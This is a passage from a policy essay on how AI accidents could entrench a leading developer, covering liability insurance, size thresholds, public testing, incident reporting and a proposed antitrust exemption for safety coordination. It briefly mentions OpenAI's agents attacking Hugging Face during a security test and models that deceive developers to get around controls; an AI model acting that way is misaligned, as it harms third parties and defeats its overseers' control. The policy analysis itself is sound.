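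An insurer also gains nothing from rules that entrench the leader. If it weighed the cost of care against the $4 billion it would lose in an accident, it would want the leader to spend $208 million on care instead of $139 million, which would halve the chance of an accident to 2.5%. If the law made insurance compulsory, the leader couldn't refuse cover to avoid a condition that it spend this much. But meeting the condition would leave the leader about $19 million worse off, so it might offer to pay a higher premium instead. If the insurer accepted, it would be paid for bearing the risk, but the chance of an accident would stay at 5%.

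Compulsory insurance reduces risk more when companies are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. In the model, a firm worth $3 billion accepts a 3.3% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. If it had to insure against the full amount, and the premium depended on how much care it took, the chance would fall to 1%.

Trout thinks the largest AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that insurers could cover, but that many start-ups couldn't. He also draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its current assets. The company may take more care than is best for society if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but it takes too little if the main threat is running out of money. Trout suspects that most AI start-ups are in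 the second position, because they worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. The leader has larger future profits to protect, which gives it a strong reason to avoid an accident that would destroy it, but not to avoid one it would survive.

It is uncertain whether insurers can judge the danger. They have sometimes done better than governments. A 1981 study calculated from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of reactor operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. But insurers failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout concludes that they price rare disasters fairly well once they have recognised the danger, and badly when they haven't thought of it. AI will probably involve both kinds of danger.

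### What insurers covered in 2026

When Trout wrote in December 2025, ordinary business insurance policies probably still covered most small losses from AI, because few mentioned it. They offered less protection against disasters, since they typically excluded acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure, and limited the payout on any one claim. Specialist start-ups and a few large insurers, including Munich Re and Chubb, had begun to sell cover for AI, but only for small and medium-sized accidents.

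During 2026 many insurers became more cautious. By August they seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks, according to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most business customers hadn't checked whether they were still covered, as Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. There was no common standard. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a divided market in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. The new exclusions may cause disputes of their own, which Lyons (2026) expects in *Arising Out of AI?*

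Even a leading developer can't insure itself fully. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that insurance didn't pay all of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This lack of full coverage has some benefit for safety, because a developer that has to pay for its own accidents has more reason to prevent them.

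But the lack of insurance may help the leader in another way. Anthropic's filing also disclosed that it has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit. Customers whose own policies exclude AI will value such a promise, and will trust it more from a company with billions of dollars than from a start-up. As insurers withdraw, customers may therefore move towards the largest developers. If an accident made insurers withdraw faster, the leader could gain even if no legislature responded.

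In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Allen wants the government to help build a strong AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses will adopt AI faster. Such a market would also help small developers compete for cautious customers. It would make accidents less likely only if insurers checked what they were insuring.

### Who could afford compulsory cover

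Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, wants compulsory insurance only for the few most advanced developers and only against specified catastrophes, including some that insurers normally exclude. Each developer would need cover of about $2 billion or more.

A requirement to carry a fixed amount of insurance could shut out small developers if it applied to everyone. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and he doubts they would offer much more than $500 million. At 8%, cover of $500 million would cost $40 million a year, which is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion and 40% for one that takes in $100 million. If Congress introduced the requirement after the leader caused an accident, the requirement could produce an entrenchment gain, as a licensing law could.

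The burden would be more even if insurers could measure the risk well. A small developer with few users is usually less likely to cause a huge loss, so it should pay less for the same cover. But insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand, and inspecting a model costs about the same whether its developer is large or small.

A shortage of insurance could be worse for small developers than a high price. The largest companies often have captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent. If the law accepted captives, these companies could meet the insurance requirement with their own money while other developers couldn't find an insurer. A captive also has little reason to challenge its parent's decisions. Trout would therefore ban captives for this purpose and encourage the developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to offer cover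 jointly.

Lawmakers could instead require small companies to carry less insurance, as the nuclear rules do. The owner of a reactor with a capacity below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of insurance and does not have to contribute when other owners have accidents. The federal government pays for any further damage up to a total of $560 million, so taxpayers could owe $486 million or more. A small reactor contains less radioactive material than a large one, but a small AI developer's model may be able to do as much harm as the leader's. A lower requirement could therefore leave the small developer's victims with most of the loss.

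If votes in a mutual insurer depended on premiums and the leader paid 60% of the premiums, the leader could decide what every rival had to do to get compulsory insurance. It might, for example, require a kind of safety laboratory that it already had and its rivals couldn't afford. Giving each member one vote would prevent this, but several small developers could then outvote the leader and set conditions that were too weak. Outside directors or a regulator with the power to reject the mutual's conditions would make either outcome less likely.

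## Safety rules that do not reward the firm at fault

Courts and insurers can only put a price on the entrenchment gain, but legislators could prevent it. In the model, the leading firm's net stake is L + R − qG. A law can lower q (the chance that an accident brings new rules), lower G (what those rules are worth to the leader), or impose an extra penalty on the firm at fault.

### Rules in place before the accident

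Passing safety rules before an accident lowers q, because an accident can't bring about rules that already exist. In the model's main example, this brings the leader's chance of an accident back down from 5% to 2%.

The leader still gains, however, because early rules leave the barrier to entry in place. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for mandatory testing for several dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The critics could be right, but the rules could still give Anthropic more reason to avoid an accident.

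*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes a permanent expert agency that would both enforce safety testing and promote competition. Such an agency could tighten its requirements after an accident, so q would not fall to zero. If early rules gave the leader three quarters of its $5 billion gain, and an accident had a 60% chance of bringing the remaining quarter, the chance of an accident would be about 2.4%.

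To act early, legislators have to guess how the technology will fail. They may also not act early at all, since both of the big American drug laws stalled until people had died. A smaller step would be to decide in advance only how the government will respond to an accident, for example by applying emergency requirements first to the firm at fault. Companies might accept such a rule more easily before they know which of them it will affect.

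### Exempting small developers

Size thresholds lower G by sparing the leader's smaller rivals the cost of the rules. The main AI laws set them as follows.

| Law | Computing used to train the model | Annual revenue for the full duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ calculations | More than $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
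| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ calculations | More than $500 million | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ calculations | No threshold | "Without undue delay" |

The computing threshold alone excludes most start-ups. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations costs about $139 million. Reaching the European threshold costs a tenth as much, and a young company that crosses it has the same basic duties as Google.

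The usual objection is that danger doesn't depend on size. A small developer can copy much of a leading model's ability by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the copy doesn't reliably inherit the original's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that by mid-2026 models with published weights were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattack skills. A company far below every threshold could therefore release a model about as dangerous as the leader's previous one. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

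A threshold can also discourage growth. Suppose a developer keeps 15% of its revenue as profit, and the full duties cost $20 million a year. At just under $500 million in revenue, it earns $75 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it needs about $633 million in revenue to earn the same profit. It might stay small or sell itself to the leader, and either would help the leader. Duties that increase gradually with revenue would avoid most of this problem.

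### Publicly funded testing

If the government does the testing, small developers don't have to pay a large fixed cost. This lowers G without exempting anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading models at public expense. Just Security notes that a US executive order asks developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release, though participation is voluntary.

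If a public laboratory produced the $400 million of evidence a year for each of the three developers in the first invented example, the total cost would be $1.2 billion a year. A levy in proportion to revenue would charge the leader $1,143 million and each rival $29 million. The rivals could probably stay in the market, and the law would leave the leader worse off financially. The leader would no doubt object to paying for its competitors' tests, but taxpayers could pay instead.

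Free testing can still be slow because a government laboratory must hire people whom developers would pay far more. Developers might also test less themselves if they expect the laboratory to find their mistakes, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues, where a requirement on one company led another to stop investing in safety.

### Stricter duties for the firm at fault

A regulator could also make the firm at fault wait longer than its rivals for a licence. The FAA did something similar when it limited Boeing's production after the panel blowout in 2024.

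Suppose a new model would earn the leader $300 million a month, and the new licensing law makes the firm at fault wait six months longer than everyone else. If the leader is at fault, the wait costs it $1.8 billion. With a 60% chance that the law passes, the leader's net stake rises from $2 billion to $3.08 billion, and its chance of an accident falls from 5% to 3.2%. The wait would have to last almost 17 months to cancel the whole entrenchment gain. Customers would meanwhile go without the leader's new models, and some would turn to products that might be less safe.

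A penalty this large also gives the company a strong reason to hide an incident. If outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering a hidden incident, and discovery brings the same wait plus a fine, honesty pays only when the fine is at least $4.2 billion:

0.3 × (1.8 + 4.2) = 1.8

SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. Raising the chance of discovery would help more than any realistic fine. If that chance were 80%, a fine of $450 million would be enough.

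Aviation rules treat near misses and accidents differently. American pilots normally escape a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, but this protection doesn't cover accidents. An AI law could likewise protect a developer that promptly reports a near miss, and impose the longer wait only after incidents that harm outsiders.

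### Reporting and investigation

Mandatory reporting makes it riskier to hide an incident, but only if the law covers that incident. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to produce it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test and injured nobody, so a lawyer could argue that SB 53 didn't require a report.

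California also keeps the reports confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries. That may encourage companies to report, but legislators who can't tell which company was at fault are more likely to write rules for all of them.

An independent investigation could show legislators whether one developer was at fault. If it found that the developer had ignored its own alarms, legislators would have less reason to burden its rivals, and both q and G would fall. Victims would also find it easier to prove their case, which would raise L. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) calls for the government to examine the systemic failures behind such incidents to inform regulation.

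Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes outside evaluators who would work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this and wants governments to require it of other developers. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator that a company has invited in can't punish it for ignoring a warning.

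An investigation body with legal powers could demand records and question staff, but if it took two years, Congress would probably have acted before it finished. It would also have to persuade companies to cooperate. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, though the facts its investigators collect can be used. A similar rule for AI would encourage companies to be frank, but victims would have to prove the cause again in court.

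### Who writes the new standard

The firm at fault could raise G by helping to write the standard, for example by making its own methods compulsory. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic copies.

The firm at fault usually knows more than anyone else about what went wrong. OpenAI held the records of what its agents did, and a regulator that refused to listen to it could easily write a rule that missed the real fault. The regulator can get this knowledge and keep control of the standard by requiring the firm to hand over its records and answer questions, publishing the firm's answers, and keeping the firm's employees off the committee that writes the rule. Congress couldn't forbid the firm to lobby, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government.

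Excluding only the firm at fault from writing the safety rules would create a different bias, because its rivals would have a reason to choose requirements that were expensive for it. Causing an accident would then cost the leader more, but the rules might be no safer.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator would be a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and that a government agency oversees and approves its work. Without such an agency, large developers could write the rules for everyone, including the rules that follow their own accidents.

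### Expiry dates and competition reviews

A law that expires limits how long the leader can profit from it. If the $5 billion gain came evenly over ten years and the law ended after three, the leader would gain only $1.5 billion, and its chance of an accident would be 2.4%. The gain could outlast the law, though, because rivals that have closed may not come back.

Congress already uses time limits in this area. The draft federal law of June 2026 would have blocked state AI laws for three years. It would also have extended to 2035 a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call reports that political objections have held up a long-term renewal of that law. A useful rule can lapse in the same way, and companies may invest less in complying with a rule they expect to expire.

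Before renewing a law, legislators could ask a competition authority how many developers had left the market and how prices had changed. The agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart propose could do this, since competition would be part of its job. The timing would matter because a rise in concentration can fade within months, as it did among website vendors after Europe's data protection law.

### The antitrust exemption

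Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those fixing prices or limiting output, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps. An agreement among AI developers to release new models more slowly looks a lot like a limit on output, even if its purpose is safety.

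In his September essay, Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. One of his two main reasons was the attack on Hugging Face. He acknowledged that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

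Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It lists six kinds of risk, including theft of a model by a hostile country, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control. It would let companies share information about these risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI, if they first notify the Justice Department in writing. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that safety was its only purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

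The Hugging Face attack probably did little to bring this bill about, although the senators introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Advisers to the sponsors, who also wrote the Just Security article, had drafted a proposal the year before. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation and includes an endorsement from Google. Earlier in 2026, senators had also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

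#### Why supporters think coordination needs it

If only one developer delays a model, it may lose customers to a developer that doesn't. The delay can also be useless. If three American developers limit access to their models with dangerous hacking skills but a fourth sells a similar model to anybody, Chinese laboratories can distil the fourth developer's model.

Supporters say that fear of lawsuits prevents even modest cooperation. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security adds that the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and that a company can wait months for official advice on a specific plan. Official guidance also wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state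 courts.

Private lawsuits are a real danger. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Altman had written that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

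#### Why critics think it invites a cartel

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He has good reason to focus on the combination. Leaders who agreed to slow down would lose customers to newcomers unless something kept the newcomers out. If the law did that but the leaders still competed with one another, prices might stay low. A barrier and an exemption together would reduce both kinds of competition.

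Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, although many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred that the government regulate AI directly. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

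The critics are more convincing about shared information than about agreed delays. One of the Chamber's experts cites a 1978 case in which an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because courts applying antitrust law can't decide that competition itself is bad for the public. Developers that agreed to delay a model for safety reasons could lose in court for the same reason. But an agreed delay is also the kind of cooperation most useful to a cartel.

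In *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that a cartel would form, partly because Zuckerberg does not want Meta to join one. If Meta stayed out, the other developers would find it harder to profit from a delay, but the delay would also improve safety less.

#### What the exemption does to the leader's care

Suppose rivals' new models would cost the leader $100 million a month in profit, and the exemption lets all the firms agree to delay new models by six months. The delay is worth $600 million to the leader. If an accident raises the chance of an exemption by 30 percentage points, it brings the leader an expected gain of $180 million. In the model's main example, that gain lowers the leader's net stake from $2 billion to $1.82 billion and raises its chance of an accident from 5% to 5.5%.

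The delay could also make AI safer by giving developers more time to study their models. In the model, the extra time would cancel the increase if it made each dollar of care about 10% more effective. Amodei thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the danger, in which case the benefit would far exceed the harm. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top competition official takes the opposite view, that competition reduces risk, but nobody has measured either effect.

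The bill has some serious protections. For example, a leader that stood to make $600 million from a delay would find it hard to prove that safety was its exclusive purpose. But the companies only have to notify the Justice Department, not wait for its approval. The notices stay secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn why a model was late. The explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets applies only to the part of the bill on sharing information, although the sponsors' summary lists these practices as illegal in general. The bill also has no expiry date.

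Congress could require advance approval, publish each notice once the danger had passed, and end the exemption after three years unless a competition review supported renewal. Approval would have to be quick, because a delay is useless once a competitor has released its model. The government could instead order the delay itself, so the companies wouldn't need an agreement. It would then have to decide how long was enough, and the leader would still profit if the order held back its rivals more than itself.
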